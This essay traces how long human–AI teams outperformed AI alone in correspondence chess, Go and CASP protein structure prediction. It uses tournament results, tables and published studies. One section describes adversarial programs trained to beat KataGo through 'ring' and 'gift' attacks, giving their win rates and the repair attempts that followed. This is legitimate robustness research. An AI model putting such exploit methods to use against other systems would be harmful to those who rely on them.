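Before strong engines, the best correspondence players won by large margins. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, played from 1965 to 1968, with twelve more wins than losses. As late as 1996, Edwards won the North American Invitational with nine more wins than losses. The margins in later finals were much smaller. The figures for the 29th final come from the table in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*.

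| World final | Winner | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Hans Berliner | 12 |
| 28th | Leonardo Ljubičić | 4 |
| 29th | Aleksandr Dronov | 3 |
| 32nd | Jon Edwards | 2 |
| 33rd | Ten players jointly | 1, through an opponent's death |

Berliner's margin measures how much better he was than other human players, not what a human adds to an engine. It also shows that correspondence players once made many mistakes that a stronger player could exploit. Engines have since removed most of these mistakes, even for players who used to make many.

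The 32nd final still had 17 decisive games out of 136, but one player lost 13 of them. The 120 games among the other 16 finalists produced only four wins. Edwards tied with three others and took the title on a tie-break worth a quarter of a point. He wrote that one of his two wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

Nobody won a game through better play in the 33rd world championship final, which had 17 players and ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), the federation's own account, counts 126 draws and 10 wins, and attributes all ten wins to the sudden death of Dronov, the former champion. The ten opponents who were awarded those games had drawn all their others, so they share the title. In November 2023, when 55 games had already been drawn, a contributor to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023)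 predicted that the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move. Ten days before Dronov died, another contributor added that a player might withdraw.

The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players, because the federation could not find 17 who had qualified and were willing to play. By late August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, all in draws, according to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. The remaining games could still produce a winner, because quick draws finish first and wins can take longer. In the 28th final, Ljubičić's fourth win came 27 months after the start. The federation plans to start the 35th final in 2027 but is again unsure of finding enough players. Entries to the preliminaries, however, rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026.

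Draws had become common well before the neural-network engines that Edwards blames, so those engines probably just raised a rate that was already high. ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess* (2015) put the share of draws in top tournaments at 80% to 90%, and about 87% of the games in the 28th final were drawn. In a later forum discussion, *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* (NNUE is the type of neural network that Stockfish adopted), one contributor calculated that the share exceeded 95% among roughly the thousand strongest players, and argued that the problem would have become serious even without neural networks. Nickel's most recent figure is around 98% for many tournaments (*Not all draws are the same*, 2025).

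### What the draws can and cannot reveal

An obvious explanation for the draws is that the humans no longer do anything useful. Uski joked that the 33rd final was 17 versions of Stockfish playing each other, and if every player accepts the same engine's choices, one would expect many draws.

But the same list would appear if chess between strong engines had come so close to perfect play that nobody could add anything visible, which is the ceiling effect described earlier. Suppose that an engine playing alone would lose one game in 200 to the finalists, and that a human working with it would prevent every such loss. The human's contribution would be real, yet the engine alone would still have about a 92% chance (0.995 to the power of 16) of getting through a 16-game final without losing. It would have to play about 600 games to have a 95% chance of losing at least one. A single entrant would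 need about 37 finals to play that many, which would take about a century at the pace of the 33rd final.

Another difficulty is that every game in these finals is between two human–AI teams, so the results include no direct comparison with AI alone. If all the human finalists contribute equally, their contributions cancel out in the results, however large they are.

Edwards tells sceptics that the draws are so frequent because every grandmaster at this level has learned to work with engines and puts an enormous amount of time into it. He says "let them prove it" of those who claim they could hold the same draws by running Stockfish on a laptop.

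The players point especially to the opening. Edwards says White should avoid long forced sequences, because they give the other side's computer a clear path to equality, and keep enough pieces on the board to make the defence difficult. He admits that in three of his games as Black in the 32nd final, his opponent chose a line in which the computer could find the draw. In such games, the opponent's poor choice of opening was the human decision that mattered, and Edwards had little to add.

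Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, made a similar case to Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*. Before a game he studied his opponent's past openings and looked for lines that nobody had tested properly. During the game he had the engine analyse his own ideas, as well as moves that neither he nor the engine had yet examined. He was still using a computer from 2008, and thought that someone who merely copied an engine could reach a respectable rating but not the top. He did not expect this to last, because as players solved more openings, it would become possible to assemble a set of safe ones and never lose. The 33rd final, which began four years later, looks much like what he described.

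His account is more convincing about 2018 than about the present. A Chinese online database now gives neural-network evaluations of opening moves and variations, so a program can do part of the research that humans used to do. A well-chosen opening also no longer seems to win games against the best opponents. Before the 32nd final, Edwards searched his fellow finalists' repertoires for weaknesses and found nothing convincing.

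### A contest that would settle more

Entering an unattended engine in a world final would test Edwards's claim. The engine would need hardware as good as the other players', and the organisers would have to fix its thinking time in advance and require it always to play its first choice, to avoid quarrels like those over the operators in Nickel's match. If the engine lost several games, the humans would clearly be adding something. If it drew every game, sceptics could say that matching the champions' results doesn't require a person, though humans might still have a small advantage that the draws didn't reveal.

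The closest thing to such a test took place around the beginning of 2005, when three operators from Nickel's six-engine match entered tournaments against correspondence players of various strengths and scored about 50% in 30 games. Nickel did not know which programs they used or how much they intervened, so even this result does not settle the postman question.

A contest that avoids the ceiling would have to begin from unequal positions. Engine tournaments already do this because the top programs draw too often from the normal starting position. The organisers choose openings that favour one side, and each pair of opponents plays every opening twice, once with each colour. ICCF has arranged a similar tournament. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread begun by Uski (2025), one of the tournament's participants expected 99% of the games to be decisive. That could be too many, because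 if White wins both games from every opening, the opponents finish level and the test is again useless. The best positions would lie close to the border between a win and a draw, where a small improvement in play could change the result. Games from such positions between centaurs and an unattended engine would be much better at showing whether a human adds nothing or gives help that doesn't affect results from the normal starting position.

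The federation's own changes aim more narrowly to choose a winner when nearly everyone has the same score. Under ICCF (2025) rules, a player no longer needs more wins than losses to take a title in events that use a new tie-break based on "prediction criteria". Nickel organised a more ambitious trial with 13 players and 78 games, which began on 15 November 2025. It breaks ties with a scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist. A win earns 5 points and a loss none. An equal draw earns each player 2 points, but if one side has more material, that side gets 3 points and the other gets 1.

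Nickel expected the first results to take months. The finer scale could reveal differences that ordinary scoring hides, although a reader of his article objected that the player with more material does not always have the better chances. That objection matters for using the scores to measure what a human adds, because a centaur might collect more points by keeping an extra pawn in a position both sides know is drawn, without having played better chess in the usual sense.

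The length of the complementarity period in correspondence chess is therefore hard to determine. Engines are legal in the championship, so it does not test them against unaided correspondence players, and the date when engines overtook humans has to come from ordinary chess, where 2006 is the better choice. Edwards's win over Lobanov in 2017 is the last detailed example here of a human idea that engines had rejected and that helped win a game. The 33rd final, which began in 2022, produced no such win. Counting from 2006 to 2017 or 2022 gives a period of 11 to 16 years, compared with about 7 to 11 in freestyle chess, so more time per move probably did keep humans useful for longer. The 16-year figure assumes that the human advantage ended when it stopped showing in the results, but a contest from unequal positions could still show that it lasted longer.

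## Go after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Within a few years, Go programs went from needing large handicaps against professionals to beating the best players. Players have since learned a great deal from these programs and found strange weaknesses in them. But nobody seems to have pitted a human–AI team against an AI playing alone, as freestyle chess did many times.

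### From a four-stone handicap to none

In Go, the gap between unequal players can be expressed in handicap stones. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation points called komi. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) gives the usual values as 6.5 points under Japanese rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules, with the half point preventing ties. In a handicap game, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones on the board before White's first move, and White gives up most or all of the komi.

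Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026, values a full extra move at about 14 points. Moving first without komi is worth about half that. Two stones are therefore worth roughly 14 + 7 = 21 points, and four stones 3 × 14 + 7 = 49. This is a rule of thumb, and published estimates for a two-stone game are a little lower, at 17 to 18.5 points.

In 2012 and 2013, the best programs still needed a four-stone handicap, worth 40 points or more, to beat professionals. They judged a position by playing many random games from it and counting how often each side won. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen write that programs using this method reached the level of a strong amateur.

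AlphaGo, developed by Google's DeepMind, used neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. It beat the European champion Fan Hui without a handicap in October 2015. It then beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, 3–0 in May 2017.

March 2016 is a reasonable date for when AI overtook humans at Go. Lee won a game, so a stricter reader might prefer May 2017, but the two dates are only 14 months apart, compared with a gap of nine years between the possible dates for chess.

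AI can hardly have started making the best Go players better long before AlphaGo. In chess, Kasparov and Topalov used engines in a match eight years before programs reliably beat champions. Earlier Go programs had much less to offer. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen recall that beginners were warned not to play them too often, because their strange and inefficient moves could teach bad habits. Champions had little reason to consult them, so Go largely skipped the stage in which a weaker machine helps a stronger human.

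### The exhibitions at Wuzhen

On 26 May 2017, the day before its last game against Ke Jie, AlphaGo played in two exhibition games in Wuzhen, China. The first was Pair Go. Gu Li and Lian Xiao, both leading Chinese professionals, each had AlphaGo as a partner, and partners took turns playing their side's moves. Lian's pair won when Gu's resigned, according to the American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017).

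Each side paired a professional with AlphaGo, so the game could not show whether either pair was stronger than AlphaGo alone. The professional also had to choose every second move for his side. Unlike the human in a chess centaur team, he could not leave a move to the AI when he had nothing better to suggest. If his moves were weaker than AlphaGo's on average, the pair would be weaker than AlphaGo even if he occasionally had an excellent idea.

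In the second game, Team Go, five Chinese professionals played together against AlphaGo without help from an AI. They could discuss each decision and try out variations on a separate board. AlphaGo won by resignation. This suggests that pooling the knowledge of five professionals did not close the gap with AlphaGo, although it was only one game and the players treated the event light-heartedly.

David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, described the day as a glimpse of a future in which people would use AI tools to create more than was possible before (Google (2017)). He was expressing a hope about what teams might achieve, and he also said the day was not really about winning or losing.

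No human–AI team seems to have played a public match against an AI alone since then, so the length of the complementarity period in Go has not been measured. It may have been zero, if AlphaGo was already too strong in 2016 for anyone to correct it usefully, but it may also have lasted for years or still be going on.

### Could a professional correct the program?

A professional today would probably consult KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019. It estimates the final score as well as the chance of winning, which makes it useful for study. Morse says that someone who understands the game well can easily find mistakes in its advice. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, has sometimes said in commentaries on his own games that the move KataGo recommends is wrong and that another is correct.

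If Shin is right often enough, he could improve KataGo's play by overriding it. KataGo also has some room to improve, though Morse is confident that a perfect player would beat it by no more than about 14 points. A human adviser could add only a small part of that margin, but games between the best programs are so close that a point or two could change the winner.

The case against a human adviser is that overriding KataGo requires judgement, which is where KataGo's advantage is greatest. Morse thinks that Shin can calculate sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo. But when Shin finds two quite different lines, one leaving him seven points ahead and the other eight, KataGo is far more accurate at telling which is which. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe the same difficulty for players studying with AI. The player's moves are often good, but each of the program's moves is slightly better,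 for reasons involving the whole board that the player may be unable to work out.

Nobody has published a count of how often Shin's corrections are right. Some might be unnecessary if KataGo had more time. During a match Shin played against KataGo in July 2026, viewers who ran the program at home with much more calculation per move sometimes got different recommendations.

Go would suit a test of whether a human can improve on an engine better than correspondence chess, where nearly every game is drawn. A human using KataGo could play against KataGo alone on equal hardware, with each side taking Black in half the games. If the organisers recorded the margin in points as well as the winner, even a small improvement would show up in the average over enough games.

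### An opponent trained to find blind spots

A human can see something that KataGo misses in one kind of position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to exploit KataGo's mistakes. The adversary started from random play and faced increasingly strong versions of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

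An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked premature passes and trained a new adversary. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

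The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo made 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches before choosing. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. With ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The adversary was otherwise a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it easily. Yet the adversary can beat KataGo, which can beat professionals, who can beat Wang. No single rating scale can rank all four, so the strength of "AI alone" depends on its opponent.

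Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team and a strong amateur ranked 6 dan, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack himself. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records that he won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the KGS Go server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones, a handicap that would make a top professional virtually certain to beat any opponent. He played these games without help from a computer.

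### Repairs and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except against versions that hardly searched. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of its games against a version from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The first was continued training on ring positions, used in later versions of KataGo. The second was nine rounds of attack and repair on a version of KataGo. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's.

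| Defended program | Visits per move | Best-known attack at that setting | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" attack | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevented it from capturing one in return. The other successful attacks in the table were variations on the ring. These variations looked similar to humans, who could find the right defence about equally easily against each, but a program trained against one often failed against another.

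The defences made attacks harder, but none removed the weakness. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-times-repaired program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A human expert also reproduced several of the new attacks by hand. By August 2026, Morse said the obvious forms of the attack no longer worked against KataGo, though he believed many other weaknesses existed. He may be right about the known attacks, but earlier versions had also resisted known attacks and then lost to newly trained adversaries.

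### What a human adds by finding failures

A human could greatly help KataGo against an opponent that sets these traps. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's analysis of the games, describes the ring trap as easy for a human to see and avoid. Even a fairly weak player might spot the danger, override a few moves and leave the rest of the game to KataGo. That team would probably beat the adversary far more often than KataGo could alone, which would show complementarity against this opponent by the test used for chess.

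The same person would prevent a rare disaster but add little to KataGo's ordinary games against professionals or other strong programs. Such opponents rarely steer towards the trap, and overriding KataGo in other positions would be much more likely to do harm. KataGo had been in wide use for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had already exploited the weakness.

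A trained program discovered the ring attack, and Pelrine learned it from that program's games. Humans then worked to understand the attack, showed that it worked against other programs and helped explain what had gone wrong. Online players found further ring positions, which the developers added to KataGo's training. This work improved later versions of KataGo, much as human preparation of opening books improved chess engines that then played alone. People can still help build and check the AI, even if they have no role during an ordinary game.

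### What players learned

Professionals have also used AI to improve their play. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how that play changed, using 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021.

For each human move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both. The researchers scored the quality of the human move as

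quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move).

If KataGo's choice gave a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the human move scored 97. KataGo made these estimates by simulating 10,000 continuations for every decision, or 58 billion in all.

To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen before in the data. They subtracted that move's number from 60, the last move they examined. A game with its first new sequence on move 10 scored 50, and a game with its first on move 25 scored 35.

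The quality of Go players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Novelty also jumped, meaning that players left familiar sequences earlier. Before AI overtook humans, novel moves scored on average 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, narrowing the gap to 0.09 points.

Memorising KataGo's moves could explain some of this improvement, so Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways. Move quality still rose when they left out the roughly 40% of human moves that matched the program's choice. It also rose in moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred line. The trend in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 AI moves to the earlier data so that copying those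 moves no longer counted as novel.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. They are weaker evidence that AI caused the whole improvement, because the study compares periods before and after AI arrived, without a comparison group of professionals who did not use it. AI is still the most plausible cause, given the timing and sharpness of the change. Using KataGo to rate moves could also favour players who had absorbed its style, even when their moves did not match its first choice.

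For the complementarity period, the study shows that the best unaided human (H) improved after AI took the lead. It provides little evidence on whether a human could improve the AI's play, because the score treats KataGo's move as the correct one. If Shin Jin-seo finds a better move than KataGo's but KataGo rates it lower, the score counts his move as a mistake.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, 2026

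In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap, which he had chosen himself. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that humans cannot beat AI in an even game, but that three stones would make him the favourite.

Shin Jin-seo prepared for KataGo by playing an AI of similar strength. He told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*) that at first he lost every game, even with a two-stone handicap in his favor, but that he began to win more with practice. He put his chances below 10% if a game turned into a fight and at 60% to 70% if he could reach the endgame, so he planned to avoid fights.

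KataGo placed its second stone of the first game unusually far from Shin's corner. Shin thought the move might have lost the program a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. He later tried to split White's groups, lost the fight that followed and resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game, he followed a complicated opening sequence for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for trouble (Korea JoongAng Daily). According to Morse, he had memorised the correct replies from KataGo itself. He then broke his own rule by cutting White's central group in two, survived the fight and won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points after 221 moves, and his estimated winning chances never fell below 95% (The Korea Times).

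Shin began the third game with a lead of about 18.5 points and gave up only 7 of them, which is close to normal komi. Morse did not believe that Shin could have kept an even game close, although the result seemed to imply it. Shin had deliberately given up points to simplify the position, and a player who starts level has no spare points to give up.

The conditions also favoured him. Shin had five hours plus 30 seconds per move once that ran out, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse added that the organisers had turned down some of the features KataGo normally uses in handicap games. In such games it can use a mode trained against a copy of itself that searches less, which teaches it to try aggressive moves that a weaker opponent may not be able to answer. Shin said after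 the match that AI takes no desperate risks even when it is behind, but this may reflect the settings more than KataGo's abilities.

The gap looks larger in casual games. FineArt, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, often plays professionals online with the same handicap and one minute per move, and Morse puts its win rate at about 90%. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. Shin's result suggests that his skill, his preparation, the longer games or KataGo's settings made a difference, but three games are too few to show which.

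Shin said he still couldn't claim with confidence that he would consistently beat KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought that without ten years of learning from AI, even three stones would have been difficult for a human. The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year and may raise KataGo's settings or reduce the handicap. Annual matches would show how the gap between the best human and the machine changes, but not whether the two would play better together than KataGo does alone.

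## Protein structure prediction before and after AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which has a pocket for an iron-containing molecule that allows it to store oxygen in muscle and release it when needed. Structure prediction means working out the positions of a protein's atoms from the order of its amino acids, without the expensive experiments that reveal the shape directly.

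Unlike Go, protein structure prediction has had something close to a public match between human–AI teams and AI alone every two years for more than two decades.

### Blind trials with and without experts

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) began in 1994. Laboratories about to publish a new protein structure give the organisers the protein's amino-acid sequence but keep the structure secret. Research groups submit predicted structures, known as models, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental result. In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 groups made more than 128,000 submissions for 101 targets, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

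Groups can enter in two ways. A server is a program that receives the sequence and returns its models without human intervention, typically within three days. An expert group, which CASP also calls a human group, usually has about three weeks. Its members can run any software, read the literature, and choose or alter models by hand. We therefore use the best expert group's score as T, the performance of the best team, and the best server's score as A.

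The difference between expert groups and servers is an imperfect measure of human judgement. Expert groups have more time and can use more computing power. They have also been able to see the servers' models before their own deadline, so they could choose among dozens of programs' answers. Some "human" entries are automated methods that take too long to run as a server. Because nobody enters without a computer, CASP doesn't measure H, the performance of unaided people.

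The main score for a single protein chain is GDT_TS, short for Global Distance Test, total score. Assessors lay the model over the experimental structure and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They find the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and take the average:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

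If 60% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, the score is the average of these percentages, 82. A perfect model scores 100. Li, Schaeffer and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models*, point out that small differences in this score are hard to interpret because proteins are flexible and the experimental structure is uncertain.

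### The experts' lead before AlphaFold

Kryshtafovych and colleagues recall that methods with human input did better than servers for much of CASP's history. Experts often knew things about a protein that the programs did not use, such as its function, which mutations damaged it, or which amino acids carried out its chemical reactions. *I-TASSER server for protein 3D structure prediction* explains that this knowledge could help both to assemble a model and to choose between finished ones.

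Human experts' lead over automated servers was already small by CASP7 in 2006. The I-TASSER server, entered as "Zhang-Server", scored at least 5% higher than the next server, and its developers called it comparable with the best experts. The independent assessment, *Automated server predictions in CASP7* (Battey et al., 2007), supports them. It ranked the best server third overall, behind two expert groups, on proteins for which a related known structure could serve as a template. On proteins without a usable template, only one expert group clearly beat the server.

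The experts had least to add on the easiest proteins, where a close template had already supplied most of the structure. *A multi-template combination algorithm for protein comparative modeling* reports that Zhang-Server scored 2,415 GDT points on the 28 domains (separately folding parts of proteins) in CASP7's high-accuracy category, an average of 86 per domain.

### Foldit

The computer game Foldit tested more directly what human judgement could add. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had developed Rosetta, a program that searches for a protein's lowest-energy shape. Volunteers ran it on their home computers, where a screen saver showed the protein folding. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, Baker recalled that some volunteers wrote to complain that the computer was doing a poor job and that they could do better. This led to Foldit, in which players pull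 a protein into shape by hand and use Rosetta's automatic tools to adjust it.

Cooper and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, gave the players ten puzzles based on structures that were not yet public. The players' best models beat Rosetta's on five puzzles, were about as good on three and worse on two. The players had Rosetta's tools and competed against Rosetta running alone, so this compares T with A. Players did especially well when large parts of the chain had to move. A program that mostly accepts small improvements can miss a good shape if every route to it passes through worse ones, much as chess engines rejected Edwards's bishop move because it first appeared to lose a piece.

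The following year, Foldit players helped solve the structure of a protein-cutting enzyme from a monkey retrovirus. Researchers had X-ray data for the enzyme but had failed for more than a decade to turn the data into a structure, because they needed a roughly correct model to start from and none they had tried was good enough. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease solved by protein folding game players* (Khatib and colleagues, 2011) reported that the players produced a sufficiently accurate model within three weeks. This is impressive evidence that people could improve on the automatic methods of the time, though it comes from a single protein that the researchers chose because other methods had failed on it.

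A later contest set a different task, building a protein model to fit a map that experimenters had already measured. In *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, 469 Foldit players, two trained crystallographers, 61 undergraduates and two automatic programs worked on the same yeast protein. A team of Foldit players built the most accurate structure, once the researchers had excluded the parts of the protein without a fixed shape. Foldit players also made good use of automation. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that the winners of four puzzles based on electron-microscope data generally folded by hand first and ran small programs they had written themselves towards the end.

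### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its program AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior et al., 2020) reports that AlphaFold produced accurate models for 24 of the 43 domains that had no usable template, compared with 14 for the next-best group. Mohammed AlQuraishi, then a researcher at Harvard, wrote of a "broad sense of existential angst" among his colleagues. According to Understanding AI, they worried about whether academic groups still had a future in the field.

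AlphaFold 2, a completely different system, won CASP14 in 2020 by a far wider margin. CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations above the average a group scored on each target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold 2 a total of 244 and the runner-up just over 90. AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS was 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method.

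For some proteins, the experimental structure was no longer clearly more accurate than the prediction. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* discusses three CASP14 targets that experimenters had studied with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). For two of them, AlphaFold 2's model fitted the raw measurements at least as well as the experimenters' structure did. The exception was a protein that moves a great deal.

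DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as a human group, not as a server, so formally, a human–AI team won. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (2021), Jumper and colleagues explained that the team had intervened during the contest and had since improved the system until it performed equally well without intervention. If so, human intervention became unnecessary within months. But the developers made this comparison themselves, after the contest.

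### The end of the period for single chains

In CASP16, an independent assessment held in 2024, the best individual entry for single protein chains was Yang-Server, a server that combined AlphaFold with carefully prepared alignments of related sequences. Scores rose slightly between 2020 and 2022, then almost stopped rising. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predicted structures now match experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors did not miss the overall fold of any target.

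At CASP16, Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University compared automatic and manual use of DeepMind's public AlphaFold 3 server. He submitted the server's first five models as one entry. For a second entry, he ran the server more times and chose among the results using its confidence scores and his own inspection. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) reports that the manual work brought no significant improvement, even though he had extra models to choose from. For single domains, two targets put the automatic entry slightly ahead when he compared only the top-ranked models. The comparison reflects only one expert's judgement.

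This is a ceiling effect, but a less troublesome one than in correspondence chess. If a protein model is already as accurate as the best measurement, no one could detect a further human improvement, and it would rarely matter. Large proteins are an exception, because their models still have room to improve. Of the 21 chains or parts of chains for which even the best model scored below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 amino acids.

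The complementarity period for single chains therefore ended between 2020, when AlphaFold 2 won, and 2024, when a server led the field. It began when software overtook unaided experts, a date that is less certain because CASP never tested people without software. But by 2006 the best server was beating nearly all the expert groups, who had software too, so it would presumably have beaten unaided experts. Counting from 2006 gives a period of 14 to 18 years, or longer if servers overtook unaided experts earlier. Counting from 2020 gives at most four years, but that measures only how long experts could improve single-chain predictions once AlphaFold 2 existed.

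### Complexes and the value of more attempts

Many proteins work only when joined to others, and predicting such a complex means finding how the chains fit together. The usual score, DockQ, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct contacts between chains with two measures of how far the parts are from their true positions. A model counts as acceptable from 0.23 and decent from about 0.49.

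DeepMind retrained AlphaFold on complexes in 2021, and most groups built on that version at CASP15 in 2022. Lensink and Brysbaert report high-quality models for about 40% of the complexes, up from 8% two years earlier. The leading groups also beat AlphaFold run with its standard settings. *Unmasking AlphaFold to integrate experiments and predictions in multimeric complexes* describes one winning method, which added random noise to the neural network and generated thousands of models for each target.

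A program can add the noise and generate the extra models by itself, so the fair comparison is between the human–AI teams and that program. Their wins over standard AlphaFold don't show that such teams beat AI alone, because standard AlphaFold was no longer the best AI system.

*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the best group with a standard baseline, ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold 2. Excluding antibody complexes, the best group's average DockQ was 0.55 in 2022 and 0.59 in 2024, against 0.43 and 0.47 for ColabFold, a lead of 0.12 both times.

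More sampling probably explains a large part of this. Elofsson's figures for CASP16, on a somewhat different set of targets, are 0.46 for ColabFold and 0.53 for the AlphaFold 3 server. MassiveFold, an automated system, did about as well as AlphaFold 3 by generating about 8,000 models per target with the older AlphaFold 2. For complexes, too, Elofsson's manual entry was no better than his automatic one.

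The organisers then gave every group the MassiveFold models and let them submit again. Only three groups improved their average DockQ by more than 0.05. The leading groups gained little because most had already generated many models of their own, often with AlphaFold 3. Zhang and colleagues worry that CASP is turning into "a competition of scale" in which new methods matter less.

When thousands of models are available, the hard part is recognising the best one. Each group submits up to five models in order of preference, and a random ordering of five would put the best one first 20% of the time. AlphaFold 3 did so 25% of the time, and most leading groups less than 40%. PEZYFoldings reached 58% by using a retrained copy of AlphaFold to correct the original's confidence scores. The most successful selection therefore relied on another program, although people devised the method.

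Experts also prepared the input. One CASP16 target joined part of a large human protein, LRRK2, to a smaller regulatory protein. Most groups modelled all of LRRK2. The Yang laboratory trimmed it to the 154 amino acids around the contact and scored above 0.75, compared with about 0.4 when it used the full chain. Experimental biologists have long trimmed proteins in this way. But the laboratory's server also submitted a model based on the trimmed protein, so a human technique had become part of an automated method.

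Knowing how many copies of each protein a complex contains also helped. CASP16 withheld this information at first, and some groups searched the literature for it. Many others inferred it from known related complexes, which misled them when those had a different number of copies. When the organisers supplied the correct numbers, more than half of the leading groups improved their average DockQ by over 0.05. A person who finds the number in a paper could make a similar difference, as could a program that searches papers well.

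### Antibodies

Expert groups have their best case on antibodies, which the immune system makes to attach to foreign molecules. Proteins that have worked together for millions of years tend to change together, and AlphaFold uses these matching changes to infer which parts touch. An antibody and its target share no such history. CASP16 had eight complexes of this kind, including some with nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Zhang and colleagues counted how many each entry predicted acceptably:

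| Entry | Type | Acceptable, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| kozakovvajda | Expert group | 5 |
| ClusPro | Server from the same laboratory | 3 |
| Zheng | A leader on antibodies in 2022 | 2 |
| Wallner | A leader on antibodies in 2022 | 1 |
| ColabFold | Standard AlphaFold 2 | 0 |

The winning laboratory used docking, an older technique that tries two shapes together in billions of positions and estimates the energy of each. It refined the best candidates with AlphaFold and ranked them by AlphaFold's confidence scores. *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16* reports a DockQ of 0.83 for the laboratory's model of a llama nanobody attached to human haemoglobin. On that target, 95% of predictions scored 0.2 or lower.

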